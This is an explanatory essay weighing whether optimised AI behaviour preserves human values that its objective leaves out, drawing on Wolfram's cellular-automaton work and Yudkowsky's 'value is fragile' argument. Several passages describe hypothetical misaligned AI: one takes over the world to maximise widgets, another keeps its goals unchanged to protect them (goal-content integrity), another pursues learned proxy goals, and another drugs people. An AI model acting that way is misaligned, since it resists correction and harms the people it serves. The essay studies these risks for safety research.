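# Does optimised AI behaviour match human values when objectives are left unspecified?

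## What is searched, what is optimised and what is left unspecified

AI developers rarely write out what a system should do in each situation. They pick a score that a computer can measure, such as the share of photographs it labels correctly or the minutes users spend watching, and use an automatic procedure to search for a program that scores well. The score almost never covers everything the developers want. AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and one of its central questions is whether the resulting system still behaves as people would like in the respects that the score leaves out.

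Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, has spent decades running very simple programs to see what they do, and he thinks that most of what computation can do is of no interest to people. If so, there seems to be no reason to expect a search to settle a matter in people's favour when it gets no guidance on it. Some writers on AI safety go further and argue, on different grounds, that strong optimisation destroys the values its objective leaves out. Others answer that today's systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and judgement, so they take in a great deal that nobody had to specify. This disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using "search", "optimise" and "interest" to mean different things.

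### Systems, searches and scores

A computational system is anything that follows definite rules step by step. Wolfram describes computation as "what happens when you follow rules" in Scientific American's *A World Run with Code*. Examples include pocket calculators, neural networks and cellular automata (rows of cells that change colour according to the colours of their neighbours).

A search is any procedure that tries candidates and keeps some of them, as when someone views ten flats and rents one. The candidates can also be programs. Wolfram (2016), in *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, describes searching a trillion small programs for one that serves a given purpose, such as generating random numbers or composing a tune in a chosen style.

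Training a neural network is also a search. A network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and each combination of weights makes a different program. Training starts from random weights, so the first outputs are noise. The training procedure feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process with more examples. Wolfram's company used this method to build an image classifier that recognises about 10,000 kinds of things. Its training used 30 million images and took roughly a quadrillion operations on graphics processors. Even so, training tries only a tiny share of the possible settings. It moves from one setting to a slightly better one nearby, whereas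 Wolfram's program searches draw candidates from all over the space, so the two methods may find different programs even when they use the same score.

Something produced by a search need not search for anything itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which does no searching even though its designer searched among possible shapes for one that keeps water in. Most image classifiers are like the cap. But training, which is itself a search, could also produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the one it rates best. The network's search might then use a different score from the one used in training.

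A proxy objective is a score that a search uses as a stand-in for what the designers want, as exam results are for education. An unspecified attribute is something people care about that the proxy does not score, such as whether the pupils still like reading afterwards. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020), the computer scientist Dorsa Sadigh says that people in the street would answer "Collision avoidance" if you asked what they want from a self-driving car. A car that never leaves the garage would get a perfect score for collision avoidance. Getting somewhere is an unspecified attribute, which people leave out because it seems too obvious to mention.

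Designers leave other things out because they can't measure them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends videos or posts. Its advertising revenue is easy to measure, the quality of engagement and the diversity of content take more effort, and the well-being of the community is extremely hard to measure. The omissions are therefore probably skewed towards things people care about that are hard to measure.

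### How hard the search pushes

Optimisation pressure is how far a search moves from a typical candidate towards the highest-scoring one. Choosing the best of a million flats applies much more pressure than choosing the better of two. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed measuring it by the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved. He expressed this fraction in bits, where each bit is a halving, so a one-in-a-million result comes to about 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, assumes a default distribution, meaning what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. The same behaviour gets a different number if the default changes.

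The same objective can lead to very different behaviour as optimisation pressure increases. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* gives the example of an AI system that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10, efficient ones 15 and new inventions 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the world to turn the universe to widget production yields 10 to the power of 60. A search that reaches only the modest options leaves the rest of the world roughly as it was. The extreme options illustrate a much-repeated warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

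Two posts disagree about how often optimisation leads to extreme values. A system with a target of exactly 15 widgets has no obvious reason to acquire vast resources. The widget post replies that chance events disturb production, so the system still gains by making sure of its 15, which could mean building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. *AGI is likely to be cautious* also starts from uncertainty, but concludes that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Neither post reports an experiment. Uncertainty makes drastic action risky but also makes control valuable, and which effect is stronger presumably depends on the options open to the system and on which risks affect its score.

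### What "of human interest" can mean

Wolfram's claim is about what interests people, while the worry in AI safety is about what is good for them. The word "interest" covers both, so it helps to distinguish between behaviour that people find intelligible, behaviour they can use and behaviour that is good for them.

Wolfram's searches repeatedly find programs that are useful but hard to understand. In *Mining the Computational Universe* (Wolfram, 2019), he describes looking at one and thinking "That's really clever" without being able to follow how such a small rule works. A program that prints an unbroken row of black squares is easy to understand but useless. A video feed that keeps someone awake until three in the morning is easy enough to understand, and the viewer uses it every day but is worse off for it. The ozone layer shielded people from ultraviolet light for thousands of generations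 before anyone knew it was there, so it benefited them without their understanding it or putting it to any purpose.

Wolfram sometimes conflates what interests people with what affects their welfare. Discussing the limits of human thought with Keating on a podcast, he remarked that the things people care about are the things human minds can deal with. Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025) contains the similar claim that what excites people most is computation "somehow aligned with human intelligence". These are plausible observations about attention, but they don't carry over to welfare, since people depended on the ozone layer before they knew it existed.

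The usefulness of a behaviour also changes over time, for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour itself. Wolfram compares searching for programs to mining. A mineral has unusual magnetic properties before anyone finds a purpose for them. His favourite example of a changed purpose is the treadmill, which would have looked insane to anyone a thousand years ago.

"Human interest" should refer to what people notice, understand or can use, and "human values" to the outcomes they want or would endorse on reflection. A storm on Jupiter, for example, is of little interest to most people but harms nobody. Even if most computation is uninteresting, we need a further argument to conclude that most optimised behaviour is bad for us.

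### Selection by what?

That argument depends on how the behaviour came about. Debates about AI and human values tend to slide between four situations.

In one case, there is no selection, and someone simply runs a program picked at random. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the physical example of a humanoid robot whose joints are controlled by a neural network with random, untrained weights. The robot falls over and lies there. This is useless but benign, because causing large-scale harm takes competence, just as doing large-scale good does.

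Selection by a score unrelated to people is different, although such a score contains no more information about what people want than the random network does. It can be harmless. An employer who hires by alphabetical order of surname selects very strictly but ends up with a fairly ordinary staff, because the employer only chooses among people who already exist. But Marklund and colleagues also imagine a superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images. Such a robot would do everything in its power to bring about the highest-scoring scenes, which may look nothing like the world we know. This thought experiment assumes an optimiser of unlimited ability, so it doesn't show where a real system would fall between the employer and the robot. It does show how "most programs are harmless" and "most objectives are dangerous" could both be true.

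When designers write the objective by hand, it usually covers only part of what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work this out for their recommendation service, whose designers care about the sum of four attributes: revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the model caps the sum of the four attributes' squares at 100. The best balance puts each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. A ranking that maximises only revenue plus engagement quality pushes those two to about 7.1 each. If attributes can't drop below zero, the other two end at zero and the total is 14.1. In the run that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot, optimising the proxy helps at first, then the gains level off and reverse. The loss comes from the shared limit, since without it, raising the two scored attributes would not require lowering the others.

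Finally, the score or the data may come from people. The roboticist Anca Dragan recounts in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that researchers found it very hard to define objectives by hand, so they turned to learning them from human feedback. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of outputs, a network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the score. Developers can also skip the score and train a system to imitate what people write or do. Nobody lists the attributes in either method, but each human choice reflects many of them at once.

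Whether learning from people deserves its own category is disputed. Marklund and colleagues treat a learned score as another proxy, which can contain only as much information about people's preferences as the data supplied. On that view, a learned score is still incomplete, though it leaves less out. But their argument is about objectives based on outcomes, which they distinguish from objectives based on the actions themselves, such as imitating human actions.

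### Twenty features

Suppose a system plans a bus service by deciding twenty yes/no features. People care about twelve of them, and each of those twelve has one right answer. They don't care about the other eight, such as the colour of the tickets. The objective scores five of the twelve, say punctuality and four kinds of cost. The remaining seven, which include wheelchair access and rest breaks for drivers, are unspecified attributes.

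There are about a million possible plans (2 to the power of 20). The search gets all five scored features right, which is five bits of optimisation on Yudkowsky's measure, and 32,768 plans tie for the top score. If the seven unscored features are set like independent coin tosses, all seven are right in 256 of those plans, or one in 128. A plan drawn at random has a one in 4,096 chance of getting all twelve right, and so does a plan chosen by an unrelated score, such as one based only on the ticket colours. An unrelated score is no worse than none in this toy world because no feature affects any other, but the robot with the random objective is dangerous because its score and people's lives depend on the same matter and energy.

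The chance of getting all seven unspecified features right is one in 128, and how much that matters depends on how the features contribute to value. On average, three and a half of the seven come out right anyway, so people get eight and a half of the twelve features they care about, compared with six if there were no selection. If each feature adds value independently, the incomplete objective leaves people better off. If a single wrong feature ruins the plan, 127 plans in 128 are ruined. The arithmetic doesn't show which assumption is correct, and the claim that value is fragile, so that slightly wrong objectives lose nearly all of it, depends heavily on something like the second.

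Features can also compete for the same budget. Wheelchair ramps and rest breaks cost money that the search could allocate to punctuality. If competition cuts each unscored feature's chance of coming out right from 50% to 30%, all seven come out right about once in 4,600 tries. If the budget covers only eight right features and five of those are scored ones, at most three of the seven unscored features can come out right, so the chance of getting all seven is zero.

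Or suppose the system learned from thousands of past timetables, in which the plans that ran on time and within budget mostly had ramps and rest breaks too. If each unscored feature is then right 90% of the time, all seven are right in 48% of tries. The figure of one in 128 also assumes that the seven features are independent coin tosses. If they were always right or wrong together, the chance would be one in two, even without help from the score or the timetables.

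A correlation in the training data may not hold outside it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may go to the doors or to the red objects, since both habits earned full reward in training. Likewise, the 48% figure holds only while new bus plans resemble the old ones.

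The three main views differ over which of these versions describes real AI systems. Wolfram's picture of computation fits the coin tosses, except that each feature can come out in far more than two ways. Those who expect optimisation to destroy what it omits think that the features compete, and compete harder as systems grow more capable. Those who expect systems trained on human data to come close to human values think that the features mostly go together. Supporters of each view can find evidence for it in actual training, because developers mix their methods. For a coding agent, as Marklund and colleagues note, the reward can combine a count of passed software tests with a score learned from human judgements.

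## The view that most of what simple programs do is of no human interest

In the early 1980s Wolfram began running the smallest programs he could write down, expecting simple rules to lead to simple behaviour. Many did, but a few very short rules produced patterns in which he could find no regularity. He concluded that simple rules are enough to produce complicated computation and that it occurs almost everywhere. He has argued ever since that people care about only a tiny part of it. His argument extends from rows of black and white squares to the future of AI, and some of its steps are much better supported than others.

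### Two hundred and fifty-six rules

An elementary cellular automaton starts with a row of black and white cells and repeatedly applies a rule to produce the next row. The colour of each new cell depends on the cell in the same position in the previous row and that cell's left and right neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and the rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. As Wolfram explains in *More Cellular Automata*, writing black as 1 and white as 0 turns a rule's eight outputs into a binary number between 0 and 255, which serves as its name.

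Rule 30 has the answers 00011110, which is 30 in binary:

| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The website Wolfram Science gives the same rule as a formula: the new cell is left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. So the new cell copies the left one if the centre and right cells are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite colour.

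The first row is endless and white (0) except for one black cell (1). Directly below that cell, the new cell has 0, 1, 0 above it. Because the centre is black, the new cell takes the opposite colour from the white left cell and becomes black. One place to the left, the cells above are 0, 0, 1, which also gives black. One place to the right, they are 1, 0, 0, so the new cell copies the left one and is black. All other cells stay white, so the new row is 111. Three more steps give the rows below, which match the list in MathWorld's *Rule 30*.

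```
        1
       111
      11001
     1101111
    110010001
```

The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and carries on without any pattern that Wolfram has been able to find.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram ran all 256 elementary cellular automaton rules from a single black cell. In about two-thirds of them, the pattern never gets bigger. Typically, a cell or a small group of cells stays still or drifts sideways. The other third grow forever, most often in plain repetition, and only about 14% of all the rules do anything more complicated. Of these, 24 produce nested patterns, in which large triangles contain smaller copies of themselves, and Wolfram counts 10 that look random. Those 34 rules make up 13% of the total, and the rest of the 14% is presumably rules like 110, in which separate structures form, travel and collide.

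These percentages depend on which programs one counts. Wolfram Science reports that about 85% of a family of three-colour automata end up quite regular, much as in the elementary case. But a note in *A New Kind of Science* describes a family of 64 rules based on how many cells in a group of five are black, and 13 of them (20%) look random, compared with 4% of the elementary rules. The starting row also matters. Rule 126 produces a nested triangle from one black cell, but Wolfram's picture shows that it never settles down from a disordered row.

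Wolfram (1984) had already sorted automata into four classes by how they behave from almost any disordered starting state. In class 1, every cell ends up the same colour. Class 2 automata produce simple structures that stay fixed or repeat. Class 3, which includes rule 30, produces patterns that look random forever. Class 4, which includes rule 110, produces localised structures that move about and affect one another in complicated ways.

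Wolfram sorted the rules by how regular their patterns look, which doesn't measure human interest. A pattern can bore people because nothing happens in it or because they can't follow what happens. The enumeration does show that a rule with eight entries can produce behaviour that looks as complicated as anything in nature, and that such rules are common enough to find by looking through 256 cases.

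### Sophistication everywhere, relevance in a thin sliver

Some automata have shortcuts that let us work out the result without running every step. Rule 254 makes a cell black if any of the three cells above it is black, so a single black cell grows into a stripe that widens by two cells at each step. After a million steps, the stripe is 2,000,001 cells wide. Rule 90 looks far more elaborate, but its black cells match the positions of the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, so a formula gives the colour of any cell.

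Rule 30 seems to have no such shortcut. To find the colour of the centre cell after a million steps, one apparently has to work through them all. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when no route to its outcome is much shorter than running it. Irreducible systems still have some predictable features, which he calls pockets of reducibility. Rule 30 has one at its left edge. In each new row, the leftmost cell always has white, white, black above it, and the cell to its right always has white, black and then either colour. The rule turns both cells black, so every row after the first, including the trillionth, begins with two black cells.

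Wolfram explains irreducibility by his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the broader claim that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. If he is right, brains, computers, storms and rule 30 are all equally sophisticated, so someone trying to predict rule 30 can't expect to find a shortcut, even with a supercomputer.

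The principle generalises from cases, and Wolfram calls the support for it "progressive evidence". The best evidence is proof that particular simple systems are universal, which means they can run any program if given the right starting state. Matthew Cook, who worked as Wolfram's research assistant, proved this for rule 110. But universality is about what a system could compute if someone set it up properly, and we can infer little from it about what the system does when left alone. A universal system may also be slow or inconvenient to use. Wolfram cites our inability to make computers out of fluids as a sign of how little of computation people have mastered.

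If sophistication is this common, it can't be what sets people apart. *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2023) says that there is nothing "generally special" about human beings, and that they are distinguished by their particular biology, their planet and several thousand years of accumulated culture. People care about a computation when it connects with that history. Most computations don't, so the part that people care about and think about is "a thin sliver" of what is possible, at least for now. *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (Wolfram, 2022) calls this part "infinitesimally tiny".

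The first half of this argument is plausible even if the equivalence principle has exceptions. It requires only that many things unconnected with people do complicated computation, and the weather is enough to show that. The conclusion about the sliver is harder to assess because nobody has counted anything. In one sense it is trivially true, since there are infinitely many programs and only finitely many people with finitely many purposes.

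The same is true of books. Almost every possible sequence of a million letters is gibberish, yet libraries are full of readable books because writers don't choose letters at random. The small share of programs that interest people would be alarming if AI developers chose programs at random. They use training instead, and how much of human interest the result contains depends on what guides the training. Wolfram knows this, and has built a business on guided searches.

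### Mining for useful programs

Wolfram's program searches, which he calls mining the computational universe, need a purpose stated in a form a computer can check. The computer then runs every program on a long list and keeps those that pass. In ordinary programming, by contrast, a person chooses each line because they can foresee what it will do. Mining can find programs that no person would have thought of writing.

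Rule 30 is Wolfram's favourite success. Computers often need numbers that look random, for simulations and games for example, but they can only follow definite rules. Rule 30 is a definite rule, and the centre column of the pattern it produces looks like a series of coin tosses, so it makes a good pseudorandom generator. Wolfram recommends it for this, though he admits that nobody understands some fairly basic things about it.

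The search guarantees only what the test checks. A generator could pass every statistical test of randomness and still be useless for encrypting messages, if an attacker who saw part of its output could work out the rest. This attribute is left unspecified unless the person running the search thinks to include it. Wolfram compares technology of this sort to using a donkey to pull a cart. All sorts of complicated things go on inside a donkey, and people found one simple thing it could do for them, but it also kicks, which they didn't ask for.

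Mining therefore depends on someone being able to say what they want. Wolfram has spent much of his career building a programming language in which people can say this precisely, and he presents it as a bridge between what people think about and what computation can do. The language presumably helps most with purposes that people can already put into words. It would not have helped anyone in 1850 to ask for fractals, because people did not yet have the concept.

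### Islands of cats in party hats

In 2023 Wolfram tried to show what lies outside the sliver that interests humans. *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (Wolfram) uses an AI system that makes pictures from written descriptions and was trained on billions of captioned images from the web. Given a description, the system starts with random dots and removes the randomness in stages, steering towards a picture that fits the words. The system represents descriptions and images as long lists of numbers. In Wolfram's set-up, each list of 2,304 numbers is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and each point yields a picture.

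He began at the point for "a cat in a party hat" and moved away from it in various directions. Nearby points still produced cats, though some looked demonic. Further out the cats disappeared, though the hats sometimes remained, and beyond that the images were mostly abstract patterns. He called the region of recognisable cats "cat island". Other concepts that people have words for would have their own islands, and he called the space between them interconcept space. He estimated that each island takes up perhaps 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, of the whole space.

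The number is so extreme mostly because of the geometry, which makes it weaker evidence that human concepts are rare than it looks. A disc with half the radius of a larger disc fills a quarter of it, and a ball with half the radius of a larger ball fills an eighth. Each further dimension halves the share again, so in 2,000 dimensions the smaller ball fills 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of the larger one. Wolfram doesn't derive his estimate, but it matches the share filled by an island that reaches halfway from its centre to the edge of the space. With all 2,304 dimensions, an island that reached just as far would fill about 10⁻⁶⁹⁴ of the space, a share some ninety powers of ten smaller.

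If cat island reached 99% of the way to the edge in every direction, its share of a 2,000-dimensional space would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two billionths. Somebody walking outwards from the centre would see cats for 99% of the journey, yet nearly all of the volume would be catless, because in a space with so many dimensions almost all the volume lies very close to the edge. The figure also depends on where the space ends. Wolfram doesn't say where that is, and the numbers in such a list could in principle be as large as anyone likes.

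Even combined, the islands fill only a tiny share of the space, which supports his view. He estimates that a typical human language has about 30,000 common words, which make fewer than 10⁴⁵ different ten-word descriptions. If each description had a separate island filling 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of the space, all of them together would still fill less than 10⁻⁵⁵⁵ of it. Nameable concepts are therefore rare by volume, but volume is a poor guide to what the system will produce in use. When asked for a cat in a party hat, it nearly always makes one, because the words direct it to that island.

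When Wolfram sampled random points in interconcept space, the most common results were fairly uniform textures, but he also got landscapes, city scenes and a great many people, often in groups and often with something wrong with their faces. Headless torsos appeared repeatedly, presumably because the web is full of clothing adverts. The system had learned from pictures that people chose to take and publish, so even its images that matched no named concept were, in his phrase, "human-aligned". An arbitrary array of coloured dots would look like television static. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about raw computation, and if anything it makes images outside human concepts look more familiar than they are.

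It also equates being interesting with having a name. Many of the pictures struck Wolfram as artistic, and he reproduced dozens of them. People hang abstract paintings on their walls without having a word for what is in them. Much of interconcept space is already interesting by the ordinary test of whether people notice something or can use it.

A second experiment in the same essay bears more directly on AI. Wolfram kept the request for a cat in a party hat but damaged the network, which had 391 modules and nearly a billion weights. Setting all the weights in one module to zero often changed little more than the cat's expression, though for some modules it left only noise. When he added increasing randomness to every weight, the cat faded away. He found something similar in a four-colour cellular automaton whose rule has 64 entries. Changing one entry usually gave much the same pattern,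 and changing many gave something that looked random. Recognisable behaviour in these systems depended on very particular settings, as his general view would suggest, but it survived a fair amount of damage. A search that stays close to a program people like therefore has a better chance of finding others they like than the share of such programs in the whole space would suggest.

### Interests that grow

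What people find interesting changes over time, as it did with magnetic minerals and treadmills, and Wolfram thinks this happens partly because they find words for things. Artisans were making mosaics with nested patterns in the early 1200s, but he finds no sign that anyone discussed such patterns systematically until the late twentieth century, when the idea of fractals gave people a way to talk about them. The 24 elementary rules that produce nested patterns now illustrate a well-known concept, but they would have meant little to a mathematician in 1850.

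In *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything* (2023), Wolfram compares exploring the space of possible computations to space travel, except that people do it by expanding their concepts rather than by sending out spacecraft. He repeats the idea in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), writing that the vast majority of possible images lie in places "where we could have concepts, but don't, at least yet". In his view, bigger brains, or AIs, could build up concepts in many directions, and human intellectual history has followed only one of them.

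Interest can also follow exposure. Wolfram expects that if people keep encountering an unfamiliar form in the things they do, they will eventually name it and start thinking with it. An AI system that fills the world with a certain kind of picture or music could create an audience for it in this way. People would then find more of what AI produces interesting, even though no one had made the AI better suited to them. Their growing interest wouldn't show whether this was a pleasant discovery, as fractals were, or more like acquiring a taste for cigarettes.

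### Where an AI's goals come from

Wolfram applies this view to ChatGPT. Before training, he notes, its network would produce text, but the text would be "raw computation" that meant nothing to people. The trained system is interesting because training has put human material into it, from billions of web pages and millions of books. On this account, an AI's output is relevant to people only because of what its makers supply.

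Wolfram says the same about goals. Any computational system, once started, follows its rules, so its direction has to come from outside. People get their goals from biological evolution, culture and personal history. A machine "that thinks as well as any brain does" would have no such history and so, in his view, no goals of its own. In the publisher's description of the ebook edition of *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2026), "defining goals" is still a job for people.

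A machine can get aims from its training data as well as from instructions, including aims that nobody chose. Wolfram concedes this when he warns that AIs might pick up a "drive to win" from human behaviour, perhaps even against people. He also holds that one can explain almost anything either by its mechanism or by its purpose, and that the better explanation is often the simpler one. For example, one can explain a thrown ball's path by the equations of motion or by a general principle of physics that singles out that path. If goals are partly a matter of description, saying that a machine has none of its own doesn't tell us whether it will behave as though it had some. Wolfram and Yudkowsky argued over this question in 2024.

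Wolfram's more recent writing also separates trained networks from computation in general. In his 2025 essay on bigger brains, he calls it remarkable that fairly simple networks generalise from examples in roughly the way people do. He suggests that brains and networks share some universal features, and that both do something "distinctly weaker" than general computation. If so, trained networks are unrepresentative of possible programs, because they belong to a small group in which human-like behaviour is relatively common. That most of what simple programs do is of no human interest would then give little reason to expect a trained network to be alien. However, Wolfram infers the shared features from the fact that networks work, so they don't independently explain why networks work.

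Wolfram expects the resemblance to fade in the long run. AIs that interact mostly with one another would develop their own history and become a "civilization of AIs" whose behaviour people could no longer describe in terms of human goals. He compares this to nature. People can't predict the weather far ahead, but they have learned some of its regularities and built houses. He thinks they would have to live alongside AIs in a similar way, arranging their own civilisation so that the AI equivalent of a hurricane doesn't matter too much. He notes an important difference, which is that people and their ancestors have had billions of years to adapt to nature but no time to adapt to AI. There is also a second difference, since companies select AI systems for high scores and nobody selects the weather that way.

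Wolfram thinks people can't simply rule out bad behaviour in advance, because of irreducibility. If the only way to find out what a system will do is to run it, no one can check beforehand that it will never do a particular bad thing. This is a sound warning about guarantees that cover everything a complicated system might do. But engineers can often guarantee something narrower by how they build a system, just as rule 30 always produces two black cells at its left edge. A lift with a mechanical lock won't open its doors between floors, whatever its software computes. Wolfram accepts that such guarantees exist, and that designers could avoid surprises altogether by giving up irreducible computation, but he says they would then lose the full power of computation.

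It is less clear how far the warning applies to present AI. In 2023 Wolfram described ChatGPT's computations as mostly "quite shallow", because data passes through the network once for each piece of text, and a single pass is too short to be irreducible. He thought that feeding the text back in could allow deeper computation in principle but rarely did so in practice. Later systems often write long stretches of working before they answer, and many run programs while doing so, so the warning probably applies more to them than to the ChatGPT of 2023.

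Saying what people want is a separate problem from predicting what a machine will do. In the podcast episode *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm*, Joe Walker treated them as one problem when he suggested that irreducibility must make a mathematical definition of alignment impossible. Wolfram agreed that there is no such definition, but his reasons were about people. If AIs should behave as people do, they will copy people's faults. If they should behave as people aspire to, someone has to choose among aspirations that differ between individuals and cultures. He added that ethics doesn't divide into small, self-contained problems as physics often does. For example, choosing whether to save three giraffes or eighteen llamas involves the beliefs of the people who live with the giraffes and the supply chain for llama wool.

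Readers of *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, a forum post that reproduces this exchange, were only partly persuaded. One replied that engineers and social scientists also deal with countless interacting variables and can still estimate which option is better on average. That seems to answer the point about giraffes and llamas, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about aspirations, because someone still has to decide what counts as better. Another complaint was that choosing principles is only half the job, because developers must also make the AI follow them.

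Wolfram proposes a list of perhaps two hundred principles, such as "An AI must always have an owner", from which people could pick the ones they want. He arrived at the idea while wondering whether to let ChatGPT run code on his computer. Without restrictions, it might log into his accounts and send emails, but a ban on changing any file would rule out much of what he wanted it for. He would write the chosen principles into a constitution for AIs, using precise computational language as far as possible. Some terms would stay fuzzy, so he would supply examples and let neural networks work out the cases in between. His plan for telling AIs what people want therefore depends on trained networks filling in what the text leaves out roughly as people would.

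## The view that optimisation destroys the values it leaves out

Wolfram would rely on trained networks to fill the gaps in his constitution for AIs. Yudkowsky expects a powerful optimiser to leave such gaps unfilled, and has argued since 2009 that a single gap could make people lose nearly everything they care about. "Value is fragile" has become the slogan for this view, but people use it for several different claims, some much easier to defend than others.

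### Losing one dimension

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals in detail. He argued that value has several dimensions, and that losing just one of the important ones would leave the future with almost no value.

Yudkowsky's first example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values except the desire not to do the same thing over and over would find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want all the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might value everything people value except conscious experience, and would go on making discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits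 he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.

Yudkowsky thinks that boredom comes from a desire for novelty for its own sake, which evolution happened to give people and most possible optimisers would lack. Trying new things is useful to any intelligent being, but he argues that this usefulness justifies only a limited amount of novelty. Someone who spends a month in a strange town and cares only about how good their dinners are should try several restaurants in the first week and then eat at the best one every night, because each further experiment risks a worse meal. A person who wants a change anyway wants novelty for its own sake.

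He says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings unlike us, with pursuits he couldn't understand, but he thinks this would happen only if something wanted variety and worked to create it. The essay mostly asserts this, and he says the full case takes up about three-quarters of the posts he had written on the blog Overcoming Bias.

All three examples remove a whole component of value, so they don't show what happens if a mind has every component but gets the strength of one slightly wrong. A mind that got bored 10% sooner than people do might run a good civilisation. Yudkowsky himself writes that not every individual change would destroy all value. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's remark that the examples are rather specific ways of being slightly different. But he also quotes a more general claim that Yudkowsky makes elsewhere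 about an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, which nobody has: if you began to mutate it, the value of the resulting world would fall rapidly.

### Why intelligence would not supply what is missing

One objection is that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would notice that replaying one experience forever is pointless. Yudkowsky's answer depends on the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Bostrom (2012) set out the thesis in its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system without enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent system that strongly wants to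 be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use an example about titanium cubes to argue for the thesis in *Orthogonality*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book. A person who had to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family could work out how to make a great many, and wouldn't stop just because cubes are boring. They then imagine a mind in which the same calculations drive action directly, with no family involved. It could get top marks in an ethics exam, because it could work out which action is best, but it would still choose the action that makes the most cubes.

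Such a mind would also have a reason not to change its goal. It judges every plan, including a plan to rewrite itself, by how many cubes would result, and it would make fewer cubes if it came to care about friendship instead. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. He lists exceptions here too, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

The thesis doesn't require morality to be a matter of opinion. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine could be very good at achieving its goals without the ability to grasp those facts.

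The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal, and Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* similarly notes that possible designs include nice AIs as well as ones that make paperclips. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, criticises people for inferring that an intelligent AI probably will have hostile goals from the claim that it could. The criticism is fair when people do this. The thesis removes one reason for optimism, that intelligence would correct bad goals by itself, but it doesn't estimate how often training produces them. Bostrom did say that an AI with a simple goal such as counting grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, which he made before today's language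 models existed.

### Preferences that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is mainly about the argument from engineering. Its thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. In this version of the argument, developers train a system until it behaves well, rather than writing out a list of values and forgetting one, and the system ends up with preferences that nobody picked.

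Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the human taste for sweetness, which evolved because it led our ancestors to eat energy-rich food. When most sweet foods were fruit and honey, it hardly mattered whether people wanted the energy or the taste. Then chemists made sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. According to AI Frontiers' summary of their book, an AI that gains more power than it had in training might likewise discover that it can best satisfy its preferences by drugging people so that they express happiness, or by doing something even further from human flourishing.

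The comparison shows that selection can produce preferences that later diverge from what it selected for. It provides much less evidence about how far or how often they diverge. For example, people who sweeten their coffee with sucralose, which has no calories, still get calories from their meals.

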